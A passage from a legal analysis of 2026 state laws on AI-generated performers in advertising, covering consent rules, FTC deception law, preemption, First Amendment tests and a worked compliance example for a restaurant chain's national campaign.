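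Even so, the act adds less to Hawaii's law than these figures suggest. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, pointed out in February that the state's older publicity law already allowed the greater of actual damages or $10,000 per violation. It urged legislators to amend that law instead of writing a new one. The clerk may prefer the older law because $10,000 is a minimum there, while Act 247 sets only a maximum. Act 247 leaves her other remedies intact, so she can plead both. The act does add a higher ceiling, lets the attorney general sue and requires written permission, where the older law accepts consent implied from conduct.

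Hawaii does less than New York and California to make sure that a signature reflects a real choice. California's AB 2602, one of two 2024 laws on replicas that Covington's *California Passes Digital Replica Legislation as Congress Considers Federal Approach* (2024) describes, regulates performers' contracts. It makes a replica clause unenforceable if three things are true:

1. The clause allows a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
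2. It does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the way the law requires.

New York has a very similar rule in its General Obligations Law. Its Fashion Workers Act also restricts the use of AI replicas of models without their express consent, according to *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising* (4A's).

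Hawaii's act requires permission to be express and written but does not say how specific it must be. A model may have signed a release in 2015 that gave a photographer all rights to her image "in any medium now known or later invented". The hotel could buy those rights and argue that she agreed in writing to an AI copy. She would answer that permission to use photographs of her is not express permission to invent a performance. Her argument is better, but a careful advertiser would ask her to sign a new release that mentions AI and describes the ad.

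## Federal advertising law, preemption and free speech

Federal law already bans most of the deceptive AI ads that people worry about, mainly through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. State label laws fill only a small gap in federal law, and the part that goes furthest beyond Section 5 is also the hardest to defend under the First Amendment.

### An invented customer

Suppose a mattress company generates a video of "Denise", a fictional nurse from Tulsa, who says that its mattress cured her back pain in a week.

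To win a deception case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that the ad is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their decision to buy. The video misleads them about whether a real customer had this experience. It also says that the mattress cures back pain, and the company needs scientific evidence for that health claim. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

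The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies Section 5 to testimonials. Under the Guides, an endorser may be something that only appears to be a person, so they cover Denise and virtual influencers. An ad that presents its speakers as actual customers should use actual customers or clearly disclose that the speakers are not customers. The Guides are not binding rules, so the FTC would still have to prove deception.

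The FTC's rule on fake reviews and testimonials has been binding since October 2024. It bars businesses from creating testimonials that materially misrepresent that the speaker exists, used the product or had the experience described. A company that knows or should know it is breaking the rule risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, about ten times New York's maximum for a missing label.

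An "AI-generated" label might answer the charge that the ad falsely presents Denise as a real person. As Protzmann argues, it would not make her endorsement genuine, and the advertiser would still need evidence for the claim about back pain.

### The actor who makes no claim

If the ad replaced Denise with a generated woman who lies on the mattress and smiles while a caption gives the correct price, no FTC rule would require a label.

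The FTC's EndorsementGuides describe an ad in which two unidentified shoppers stand in a supermarket and one tells the other how clean a detergent gets her clothes. The Guides don't consider this an endorsement because the scene is obviously fictional. An announcer who simply speaks for the company isn't an endorser either. The FTC had human actors in mind, but its reasoning applies equally well to AI-generated shoppers.

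The FTC could argue that hiding the use of AI is itself deceptive. It would have to show that buyers care enough for the omission to be material, and it doesn't seem to have brought such a case over an ordinary commercial. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, described the agency's recent AI complaints as cases against companies that made deceptive claims when selling AI tools.

Pictures of products are different, because the FTC won a case about faked ones in 1965. A shaving-cream commercial appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper, but the crew had spread sand on plexiglass. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, the Supreme Court held that the hidden mock-up was deceptive even if the cream really could shave sandpaper, because the ad invited viewers to see the proof for themselves. The Court said an ad could use mashed potatoes in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, as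 long as it did not offer the potatoes as proof of the ice cream's quality.

The same distinction applies to AI-generated pictures. If the mattress company generates a clip of a bowling ball landing beside a full glass of wine without spilling it, the demonstration is fake, and Section 5 probably already requires the company to disclose that. A generated picture of the mattress in a sunny bedroom is more like the mashed potatoes. Pennsylvania's label requirement therefore adds more to federal law if its trigger is read broadly than if it is read narrowly.

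Federal law protects people whose voice or likeness an advertiser copies less completely than it protects buyers. A celebrity can sue for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, but a hotel clerk whose voice no customer would recognize usually cannot. Hawaii's consent rule therefore adds more protection for people like the clerk than any of the AI labels add for viewers.

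Federal enforcement is also limited, since consumers cannot sue under Section 5 and the FTC can pursue only a tiny share of the country's ads. The new labels address this gap indirectly. State prosecutors could already have sued over Denise under their states' false-advertising laws.

### Federal bills on replicas and labels

The main federal proposal on copies of real people is the NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025. It overlaps with Hawaii's law because it would give every individual a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, but it would not require a label on an invented person. The bill does not appear to have become law.

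The closest federal equivalent to a general label was the AI Labeling Act of 2023, which would have required disclosures on the output of generative AI systems. It lapsed when that Congress ended. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. No bill requiring labels on AI performers in ads appears to have advanced. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again.

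### What the executive order can and cannot do

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* (Hilfer, 2026) summarizes the order's two main tools. The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the Commerce Department must make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for certain federal funds.

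Neither tool repeals a state law. **Preemption**, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency using power that Congress gave it. An executive order binds federal officials, not New York, so a company that left the label off its ad could not cite the order as a defense. If the task force sues, a judge will decide the case under the Constitution and existing statutes. Withholding grant money may persuade a state to change its law, but the federal government can withhold it only within the limits Congress has put on each grant.

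The part of the order closest to advertising is its instruction to the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including those that force AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A mattress company that uses an image generator is arguably a deployer. But the instruction covers only unconstitutional disclosure rules, so it does not settle whether requiring a label on ads is unconstitutional.

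The task force could also argue that state label laws interfere with interstate commerce, since one New York rule can change a national campaign. That argument would be difficult to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Like California's pork law, the label laws apply the same rule to local and out-of-state businesses.

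Hilfer rightly advised advertisers not to assume that the order would displace New York's laws. A year later, New York still requires the label.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The order also told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change their AI systems' output to comply with state law, as Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reported. The agency voted 2–0 to publish a proposal and took comments until July 31, 2026.

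The FTC's proposal uses Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described the original act as a ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavoring people. Colorado had already repealed those rules, and the FTC's text refers to the "recently revised" act. According to the FTC (2026), a law like this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The FTC reasons that a company may deceive users who expect accurate answers if it steers its system's answers to satisfy a state.

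An ad label does not fit this theory. New York does not require any change to an image generator's output, because the advertiser adds the caption afterward. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests that a company may avoid deceiving people by making truthful statements about its model's aims. Because the FTC recommends disclosure for one kind of hidden AI steering, it would be awkward for the agency to call disclosure of an AI actor deceptive.

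The statement would also carry little legal weight. The law firm BCLP (2026) pointed out that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could displace the four laws, and whether it does will depend on a few words of drafting.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the preemption would cover state laws "related to AI development". A law requiring labels on finished ads regulates the use of AI rather than its development, so it would probably survive.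 California's separate requirement that AI companies embed hidden marks in their output would be at greater risk.

A Senate draft reported in September may go further. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the final preemption clause covered laws that regulate AI models or systems, New York could argue that its law regulates ads. If it covered any state law that treats AI-generated content differently from other content, all four laws would be at risk of preemption, although Hawaii could still enforce its older publicity law.

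Neither draft appears to have become law. An earlier attempt, a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, passed the House in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met Trump in late September 2026 to endorse self-regulation over government oversight. None of this has suspended any state's labeling requirement.

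### How courts judge a required disclosure

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to the labels than anything now pending in Washington. It limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, which mainly means speech that proposes a sale, and they choose among three tests:

| Test | Where courts use it | What the state must show |
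|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required factual disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to an interest such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Limits on truthful commercial speech, and required disclosures that don't qualify for *Zauderer* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not much broader than it needs to be |
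| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that single out noncommercial speech by its content | The law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because the lawyer had only a weak interest in omitting a plain fact about his services, and readers could easily have misunderstood the offer.

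In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York order that barred an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. The Court found that the order suppressed more truthful advertising than the state's interest in saving energy could justify. It also said that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state can ban it outright.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California rule requiring licensed pregnancy centers that oppose abortion to tell clients about state programs that offered it. The Court reasoned that the notice was about the state's services rather than the centers' own, and that abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court said this rule would fail even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown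 only a hypothetical problem and the burden was heavy. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

### The ruling against Hawaii's election deepfake law

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 made it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" about candidates or ballot questions during election season with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. A disclaimer removed the liability, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any other text.

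The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, sued before anyone had prosecuted them. O'Brien wanted to post, among other things, an AI-generated image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels." The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for them on January 30, 2026. Its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) permanently barred the state from enforcing the act.

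The court applied strict scrutiny because Act 191 singled out speech by subject and exempted some speakers, such as broadcasters. It accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in honest elections. But it found that the state could have answered false videos with true information, taught voters to recognize fakes, or enforced its existing laws on defamation and election fraud, and that the state gave no evidence those laws were inadequate. Hawaii's own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly to the cost.

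The act was also too broad. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it never defined, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message read by one person. The court found the act unconstitutionally vague as well, because speakers had to guess how much risk their posts created.

Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satirists. Hawaii chose not to appeal, according to *Case closed* (2026), a release from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom. The state paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to the group's case summary, *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*.

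Act 191 regulated "advertisements", by which it meant messages that support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. Such political speech gets the strongest protection in American law. The court relied on a Ninth Circuit statement that even a transparency measure must survive strict scrutiny "if it compels non-commercial speech". A product ad is commercial speech, so a judge would probably start with *Zauderer*, which the Hawaii decision does not discuss. Under *Zauderer*, New York would not have to prove that a label was the least restrictive option.

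The court's objection to disclaimers on satire is also much weaker for commercials. The court quoted *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), a ruling against a California election deepfake law, for the point that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". An AI label may make a mattress ad less attractive, but the company can still tell customers everything it wants to about the mattress.

The vagueness ruling is more relevant to the new laws, because advertisers are also entitled to fair notice of their duties. Pennsylvania's law is the most open to a vagueness challenge, since lawyers cannot agree on what "false consumer perception" means. In March 2026 another Babylon Bee case was pending before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for both California and Hawaii. Dorney (2026) supported the website against California's attorney general in *Brief of Professor Jordan Dorney as Amicus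 Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees*.

### The industry's argument and the states' reply

The advertising industry has complained that SB 1050 burdens commercial speech, MediaPost reported, and that complaint could support a respectable constitutional argument. A mattress ad that shows an AI-generated woman smiling may contain no false claims about the mattress. Some viewers may want to know whether the woman is real, but a state needs a better reason than that to require the advertiser to tell them.

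One precedent is very useful to the industry. In 1996 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had relied on the public's wish to know, but the court ruled that "consumer curiosity alone" was not a strong enough interest. An advertiser can argue the same about a synthetic performer, since the product is the same whoever appears in the ad. It can add that supporters of the New York law openly hoped to protect actors from replacement, which suggests the law is meant more to discourage a lawful production method than to inform shoppers.

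The states' best reply is that a lifelike AI performer makes viewers think they are watching a person, and a label corrects that belief with a plain fact. A milk carton creates no false belief about hormones, so the AI label is much closer to the disclosure upheld in *Zauderer*. The Second Circuit has also read the milk case narrowly since then, upholding Vermont's labels on light bulbs containing mercury in 2001 and New York City's calorie counts on menus in 2009. A label that informs consumers does not become unconstitutional merely because it also helps an actors' union.

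The reply is persuasive when the generated person sells or demonstrates something. It gets weaker as the figure becomes less prominent, because viewers who barely notice a generated face in a crowd form little belief about it.

### The three label triggers

New York's trigger, the use of any AI performer, adds the most to federal law and is the hardest of the three to justify, because it covers honest ads and background figures. The law's light burden makes it much easier for the state to defend, since advertisers choose their own wording and need to label only the performers they know are AI-generated.

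The exemptions for radio ads and AI copies of real actors make the law look less like one aimed at deception. But under *Zauderer* a state may deal with a problem one piece at a time. A court would probably uphold the label requirement for a main character but might refuse to enforce it for a spectator in the background.

California's trigger, a prominent AI performer, matches the interest better because it focuses on figures who present, demonstrate or react to the sales message. But it imposes a heavier burden, especially on radio. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20 percent of certain ads for sugary drinks, partly because the city's own evidence suggested that a smaller warning would work. California's first model phrase would also take up 20 percent of a 15-second radio spot.

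Time and space differ, and a court could avoid the problem by accepting a shorter phrase as "substantially similar". *Zauderer* does not let a state require false statements, but an advertiser with a mixed cast can use California's first phrase instead of the second. If a court applied *Central Hudson*, opponents would also point out that legislators had rejected narrower triggers, such as one limited to misleading ads.

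Pennsylvania's trigger for disclosure, a false impression of the product, is the easiest to defend if it covers only ads that misrepresent what they sell. The state could ban those ads, so it can surely require a label on them. An advertiser could question how a notice about AI prevents that kind of deception, but it would have to admit in court that its ad was deceptive.

If the trigger also covers accurate pictures, Pennsylvania would lose most of this advantage and have to give the same reply as New York. It would also have to defend the length of its fixed sentence in radio ads. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on drink warnings does not bind courts in Pennsylvania, but a radio advertiser there would cite it.

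**Hawaii's consent rule.** Act 247 does not compel speech, so *Zauderer* does not apply. Its advertising provisions resemble the rights of publicity that courts have enforced against advertisers for decades. Its provisions on harmful deepfakes outside advertising are more vulnerable to challenge because they reach noncommercial speech, though they exempt parody and satire, which Act 191 did not.

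### No lawsuit so far

Neither the federal task force nor anyone else appears to have challenged any of the four laws in court as of early December 2026.

An advertiser would not have to wait for a fine to challenge SB 1050. In the Act 191 case, the court accepted that O'Brien was injured by withholding her posts, because the law arguably covered them and the state had never promised not to enforce it. A company that wants to run an ad with an unlabeled AI actor in California could make a similar argument before January 1.

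An advertiser would need a strong reason to challenge a disclosure law in court. A caption costs far less than a constitutional lawsuit, and few brands would want the publicity of suing to avoid disclosing their AI actors. A trade association is a more likely plaintiff because it can sue on behalf of members who would prefer not to be named in the case.

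## One national campaign checked against all four state laws

No court has interpreted any of the four laws, so a company planning a national campaign has to work from their wording. Suppose a seafood restaurant chain based in Ohio wants to advertise a $14 lobster roll across the country in February 2027, when all four laws will be in force. The campaign has six parts:

- a video in which an AI-generated spokeswoman, standing in front of a plain wall, describes the lobster roll
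- a video in which a real chef talks about the roll while AI-generated diners sit at the tables behind him
- a radio ad in which an AI-generated voice, copied from nobody, reads the price and a slogan
- a radio ad in which an AI clone of a retired basketball player's voice gives his name and recommends the chain
- an AI-generated picture of the lobster roll, with no people in it, for posters and social media
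- a video of a real actor, filmed in English, whose speech AI has translated into Spanish

The table covers the case where the chain knows where its agency used AI and the ads don't make the lobster roll look better than it is.

| Part of the campaign | New York | California | Pennsylvania | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spokeswoman | Label | Label | Probably no label | No duty |
| AI diners in the background | Uncertain | Uncertain, depends on what they do | Probably no label | No duty |
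| Invented voice on the radio | No label | Label | Probably no label | No duty |
| Cloned athlete's voice | No label, but written consent | No label, but consent | Probably no label, but written consent | Written consent |
| AI picture of the dish | No label | No label | Uncertain | No duty |
| Actor translated by AI | Probably no label | Probably no label | Probably no label | Uncertain, so get written consent |

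### Why the answers differ

The spokeswoman is an easy case in New York and California. Pennsylvania probably requires nothing, because viewers who take her for a real person still have an accurate idea of the lobster roll. That could change if she says the lobster came from Maine when it came from Canada, because the video would then give a false impression of the product's origin.

The diners are a much harder case. New York's law doesn't distinguish featured performers from extras, and Croke Fairchild advised clients that labeling background figures is cautious but not clearly required by law. In California, the answer depends on what the diners do while the chef is talking, which the chain can control in editing. If he says that families love the roll while a generated family behind him bites into one and grins, the family is illustrating the sales message, and the video probably needs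 a label. If the diners are blurred and looking at their phones, it probably doesn't.

The state laws differ most on radio ads. The same recording can run without a label in New York but needs one in California. If the chain then reuses the invented voice over a video of lobster boats, California still requires a label. New York's audio exemption might no longer apply, and Croke Fairchild warned advertisers not to assume that it does. The chain would still have a good argument against needing a label there, since New York's definition requires a visual performance and a voice alone isn't one.

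The athlete's ad is the only part of the campaign that raises the same problem in all four states, because each requires his permission, mostly under laws unrelated to AI labels. In California, however, the voice might count as a synthetic performer and need a label if the clone were so poor that nobody could recognize him and the ad did not name him.

Only Pennsylvania might require a label on the dish picture, depending on what "false" means, which is unsettled. The chain could avoid the question by paying a photographer to photograph the dish.

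Croke Fairchild considered New York's translation exemption the provision advertisers are most likely to misapply. Dubbing or subtitling the actor fits the exemption. Using AI to match his lip movements to the Spanish may not, because that alters his visual performance as well as his language. But the chain can also argue that he is not a synthetic performer, because he is still recognizable.

That argument is stronger for his face than for his voice. If the software gives him a stock Spanish voice instead of a copy of his own, California could treat the voice as a synthetic performer, and the chain would then need the exemption. Hawaii's law probably doesn't apply, because the actor did appear in the video. But he never spoke the Spanish words, so the chain should get his written permission for them.

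A bad translation could create a new problem in Pennsylvania. If the actor offers "lobster-flavored bisque" in English and the software turns this into "lobster bisque" in Spanish, the ad misstates what is in the soup. Pennsylvania might then require the label, provided the chain was at least reckless. The chain would also have an ordinary false-advertising problem. A Spanish speaker should watch the video before it runs.

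The chain's Ohio address probably makes no difference. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) interpreted New York's law as applying to any company whose ads reach consumers in the state. Croke Fairchild called the question "genuinely open" but still advised clients to treat national ads as covered.

### The four laws side by side

| | New York | California | Pennsylvania | Hawaii |
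|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | June 9, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | December 21, 2026 | July 14, 2026 |
| Trigger | A synthetic performer that the advertiser knows about, except in audio ads | A prominent synthetic performer, including a voice | AI content that gives a false impression of the product's nature, origin or authenticity | A realistic AI copy of an identifiable person |
| Required wording | None set, but the ad must disclose a synthetic performer | "This performance features a synthetic performer", "no human performer is depicted", or similar words | The ad "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence" | No label; the person must give express written permission |
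| Who is liable | A business that makes an ad for its own goods or services | A person who creates an ad and has it published | An advertiser who acts knowingly, recklessly or willfully | A person who knowingly publishes the copy or has it published |
| Who can sue | Not named, probably the attorney general | Public prosecutors and people who lost money | The attorney general and district attorneys | The person copied, or the estate for ten years; the attorney general for an injunction |
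| Penalty or damages | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation | Civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation; also a misdemeanor, with up to six months in jail, a $2,500 fine or both | Civil fine of up to $3,000, plus attorney fees and costs | Up to $25,000 per ad or actual damages, plus attorneys' fees, and punitive damages for malice |

New York sets fixed penalties. Under the New York State Senate's text, a violation "shall result in" a penalty of $1,000 or $5,000, which seems to prevent a judge from imposing a smaller one. California and Pennsylvania set only maximums, so their courts could impose a small fine for a small or innocent mistake.

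### What ten unlabeled ads could cost

Suppose the chain cuts the spokeswoman video into ten different ads and labels none of them. If each ad counts as one violation, however often it runs, New York's penalty is $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other nine:

$1,000 + (9 × $5,000) = $46,000

New York's law does not say that an ad is the right unit. The total changes a great deal with other ways of counting:

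| What counts as one violation | Violations | Total in New York |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 1 | $1,000 |
| Each ad | 10 | $46,000 |
| Each ad on each of 30 days | 300 | $1,496,000 |

The chain could also dispute the $5,000 rate. It might argue that a "subsequent" violation is one that happens after the state has penalized the company, so all ten ads are first violations. That would reduce the total to $10,000. The statute doesn't define "subsequent," and no court has ruled on it.

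In California, the same ten ads, counted the same way, would carry a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Pennsylvania and Hawaii would probably add nothing, since the spokeswoman doesn't misrepresent the food or copy anyone. So the chain could face about $71,000 in civil penalties for the ten ads, not including legal fees.

The athlete's ad could cost the chain more than all ten. If he normally charges $400,000 for a radio campaign, his actual losses under Hawaii's law could be more than five times the $71,000. The chain should therefore check its permissions before it works on captions.

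### One label for three states

No single phrase in the three labeling laws satisfies all of them, but a two-sentence label can:

> This performance features a synthetic performer. This ad contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence.

The first sentence is one of California's two model phrases, and the second contains Pennsylvania's required statement. New York prescribes no wording, but its law requires the ad to disclose that it contains a synthetic performer, and the first sentence does that. Other labels that the chain might consider do less well:

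| Label | New York | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Probably not enough | Probably not enough | Probably not enough |
| "This advertisement contains one or more synthetic performers generated using artificial intelligence" | Enough | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
| "This ad contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence" | Probably not enough | Not enough | Enough |
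| The two-sentence label | Enough | Enough | Enough |

The long label in the second row is Croke Fairchild's most conservative suggestion for New York. The firm also offered plainer versions, including "The performers shown in this ad are computer-generated and are not real people." This wording is much easier to understand than "synthetic performer", but it would be false on the video with the real chef. The chain could also use a combined label, with one sentence about AI content "including a synthetic performer", but this saves only two words and gives a California plaintiff an argument against the label.

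The label also has to meet Pennsylvania's and California's rules on timing and visibility. At ordinary subtitle speed, 18 words take about six seconds to read, so the simplest solution in a short video is to keep the label on screen throughout, inside the picture and close to the spokeswoman. Croke Fairchild recommended the FTC's usual test for New York as well, under which the label should be near the relevant content, large and clear enough to notice, and not hidden in fine print or behind a link.

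The firm advised using a Spanish label for a Spanish-language ad. That is sensible, though California's act gives its model phrases only in English and does not mention translations. A cautious advertiser could show the label in both languages if there is room.

Few ads in the campaign need both sentences of the label. The spokeswoman's video would need both if she were holding an AI-generated lobster roll, at least on the broad reading of Pennsylvania's law. But she stands in front of a plain wall with no food, so the first sentence should be enough. The sandwich picture shows no performer, so it can use the second sentence alone. On the radio, the full label takes about eight seconds to read, more than half of a 15-second ad. The chain should use only California's phrase there, since it takes about three seconds.

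### One national version, state versions or no AI people

The chain could label the spokeswoman's video the same way in every state. This is the obvious choice for network television, where every viewer sees the same ad, and Loeb & Loeb expected large companies to favor this approach. The chain would need only one file and one legal review, and it wouldn't risk running the wrong version in California. But viewers in 47 states would see a label that their states don't require, and the chain would lose sales there if labels put customers off.

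Running separate versions of an ad in different states is easy with posters, which stay in one place, and fairly easy with local radio. It works less well on television, because a station's audience may include people in states with different rules. Philadelphia's stations also serve southern New Jersey and Delaware, and New York City's reach Connecticut. Online platforms can target ads by location, though not perfectly, and people can save videos and repost them to viewers in other states.

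Running separate versions also means managing more files. One video with and without a label, in English and Spanish, and in three lengths makes 12 files. If someone sends an unlabeled version to a Sacramento station by mistake, not knowing about it may not protect the chain, because California's label requirement has no knowledge condition. Jablon and Malouf recommended a "state-specific approach to compliance", but a company can check each state's rules and still run one version everywhere.

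The chain could avoid using AI-generated people by hiring an actress, a voice actor and some diners. It would then not need the labels that New York and California require, and the difficult question about background figures would not arise. The chain would still have to address the dish picture and the athlete, and check any stock footage.

The chain could avoid the same labels by licensing an AI "twin" of a real model, as Manatt expected some advertisers to do. But the model's fee may use up much of what the chain hoped to save.

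A mixture is probably cheapest for this chain. It can run the spokeswoman's video with the same label everywhere and hire a voice actor for the radio ad, where a label would take up three of every 15 seconds. It can photograph the lobster roll and film a dozen real diners on the same day as the chef. It would still have to either sign the athlete or drop his ad.

### What a label cannot fix

Adding "AI-generated voice" to the end of the athlete's ad does not replace his permission, and the label would show that the chain knew the voice was a copy. Even with his signed permission, the script should not contain false claims, such as that he goes every Friday if he has never eaten at the chain.

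The spokeswoman could cause a similar problem. If the agency has her say "I've been coming here since I was six," she becomes an invented customer, and labeling her as AI-generated would not make her endorsement genuine. The chain should delete that line. She could still say "The lobster roll is $14 until Sunday" if the price is correct.

If the generated image shows a lobster roll full of claw meat and the real one is mostly imitation crab, the chain needs to replace the image or improve the roll.

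### Keeping records without creating problems

Croke Fairchild advised companies to start with ads now running, because New York's law already applies to them. The chain would therefore check last summer's posters and the pictures on its ordering page before working on the February campaign. Jablon and Malouf's searchable inventory is a good way to organize the results. An entry for the generated diners might list the file name, the software, the date, the prompt, the person who made them and every ad that uses them.

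The prompt is worth keeping as evidence of whether the diners were based on a real person. "A friendly family of four eating lunch" is good evidence that they were not. A prompt that names a famous actress suggests that they were, which could matter in Hawaii, where the law applies only to imitations based on a particular person.

These records can also give a company the actual knowledge that triggers its duty to disclose under New York law. Croke Fairchild still recommended keeping them, partly because a company needs the same information to claim an exemption.

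It is unclear whose knowledge counts in New York. An early version of the bill expressly counted what an "agent or employee" knew, but legislators removed those words. If a junior designer generates two diners to fill an empty table and doesn't tell the marketing director, the chain could argue that it did not know about the diners. A prosecutor would answer that a company can know things only through the people who work for it, and that seems the better argument for something a designer did as part of the job.

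Croke Fairchild suggested checking in writing, before an ad runs, whether it contains anything that may be a synthetic performer, whether an exemption applies, and whether the label is there. Those questions cover New York, but for the other states the chain should also ask whether AI has copied a real person and whether it has changed how the food looks. Someone who knows the menu should answer the last question.

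### Contracts with agencies, franchisees and performers

The chain's contract with its agency should require the agency to identify every AI-generated person in the ads it delivers. It should also make one company responsible for adding the label and keeping it in place when an ad moves from television to Instagram. Croke Fairchild thought contracts mattered especially in New York, where the law doesn't make clear whether the brand or its agency is responsible, though the firm thought the brand was primarily responsible.

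The firm also recommended indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses. With an indemnity from the agency, the chain could recover its $46,000 if the agency can pay, but New York could still sue the chain.

Franchisees need the same rules. The owner of one restaurant in Fresno may make a video with an AI-generated chef without speaking to the chain's lawyers. CCIA predicted that private lawsuits under California's law would fall hardest on local broadcasters and small advertisers, which would include this owner. The chain could supply approved videos with the label already in the picture.

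Influencers pose a similar risk because the chain pays for posts it doesn't make. Croke Fairchild suggested training them, approving AI-generated material before they post it, and reserving the right to have bad posts corrected.

The athlete's contract should be for one specific job. Manatt warned that companies cannot rely on open-ended consent in New York or California, or where the actors' union contract applies, and recommended getting permission for each use. His contract could cover one 30-second radio ad in English, with the script attached, for broadcast in the United States from February to April 2027. Ideally, it would also let him approve the finished recording and require the agency to delete the voice model afterward. Because of New York's and California's rules on replica contracts, he should have a lawyer or union representing him.

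The actor in the translated video needs a shorter clause that lets the chain use AI to translate his speech into Spanish and, if it wants, change his mouth movements. If the chain instead makes the spokeswoman a licensed "twin" of a fashion model, New York requires separate written consent for creating and using the replica, according to Manatt. If the chain has signed the union's contract for commercials, it must also follow that contract's rules on synthetic performers.

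### Labels from AI tools and platforms

Some AI tools can add a visible label automatically. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required covered AI companies to give users the option of a clear, conspicuous label identifying images, video or audio as AI-generated. A 2026 amendment shifted the act's emphasis toward hidden marks, so some tools may not offer this option.

Some social media platforms also let advertisers mark an upload as AI-generated, and some platforms add the mark on their own. The chain should use these settings where a platform requires them, but a platform's mark would not replace the label in the ad. The phrase "AI-generated" alone is probably too vague under all three states' laws, and a mark beside a video disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

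If the chain later uses the spokeswoman in Europe, it will also have to check the European Union's labeling rules for AI content. Croke Fairchild noted that these rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, and that a label designed for New York will not necessarily satisfy them.

### Has a fifth state passed such a law?

No other state appears to have enacted a law specifically requiring AI labels in commercial advertising as of December 6, 2026. The closest proposal may be the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2995* (2026), which would bar anyone from using AI to sell or offer goods or services without a clear and conspicuous notice to the consumer. The bill doesn't require that the ad show a person or mislead anyone about the product, so it could apply to all six parts of the lobster roll campaign, and perhaps to an AI-written slogan. But it went to a Senate committee on AI and social media on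 February 18, and no later action is listed.

Pennsylvania's broader House bill, which LegiScan's *PA HB95* (2026) lists as pending in a Senate committee, lapsed when the legislature's two-year session ended on November 30.

More states have laws on copying real people. Manatt listed Illinois and Tennessee, along with New York and California, among the states that have created or expanded publicity rights in response to AI. The chain therefore also needs the athlete's permission in Chicago and Nashville, although it doesn't have to label its radio ads in either city.

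## Whether the labels inform consumers or discourage AI performers

Advertisers could avoid the New York and California labels by hiring human actors. Some critics think legislators in those two states wanted this more than they wanted to inform viewers, and statements by the laws' supporters back up that view. The two main experiments on labeled ads suggest different answers about whether labels push advertisers back toward human actors.

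### The charge of job protection

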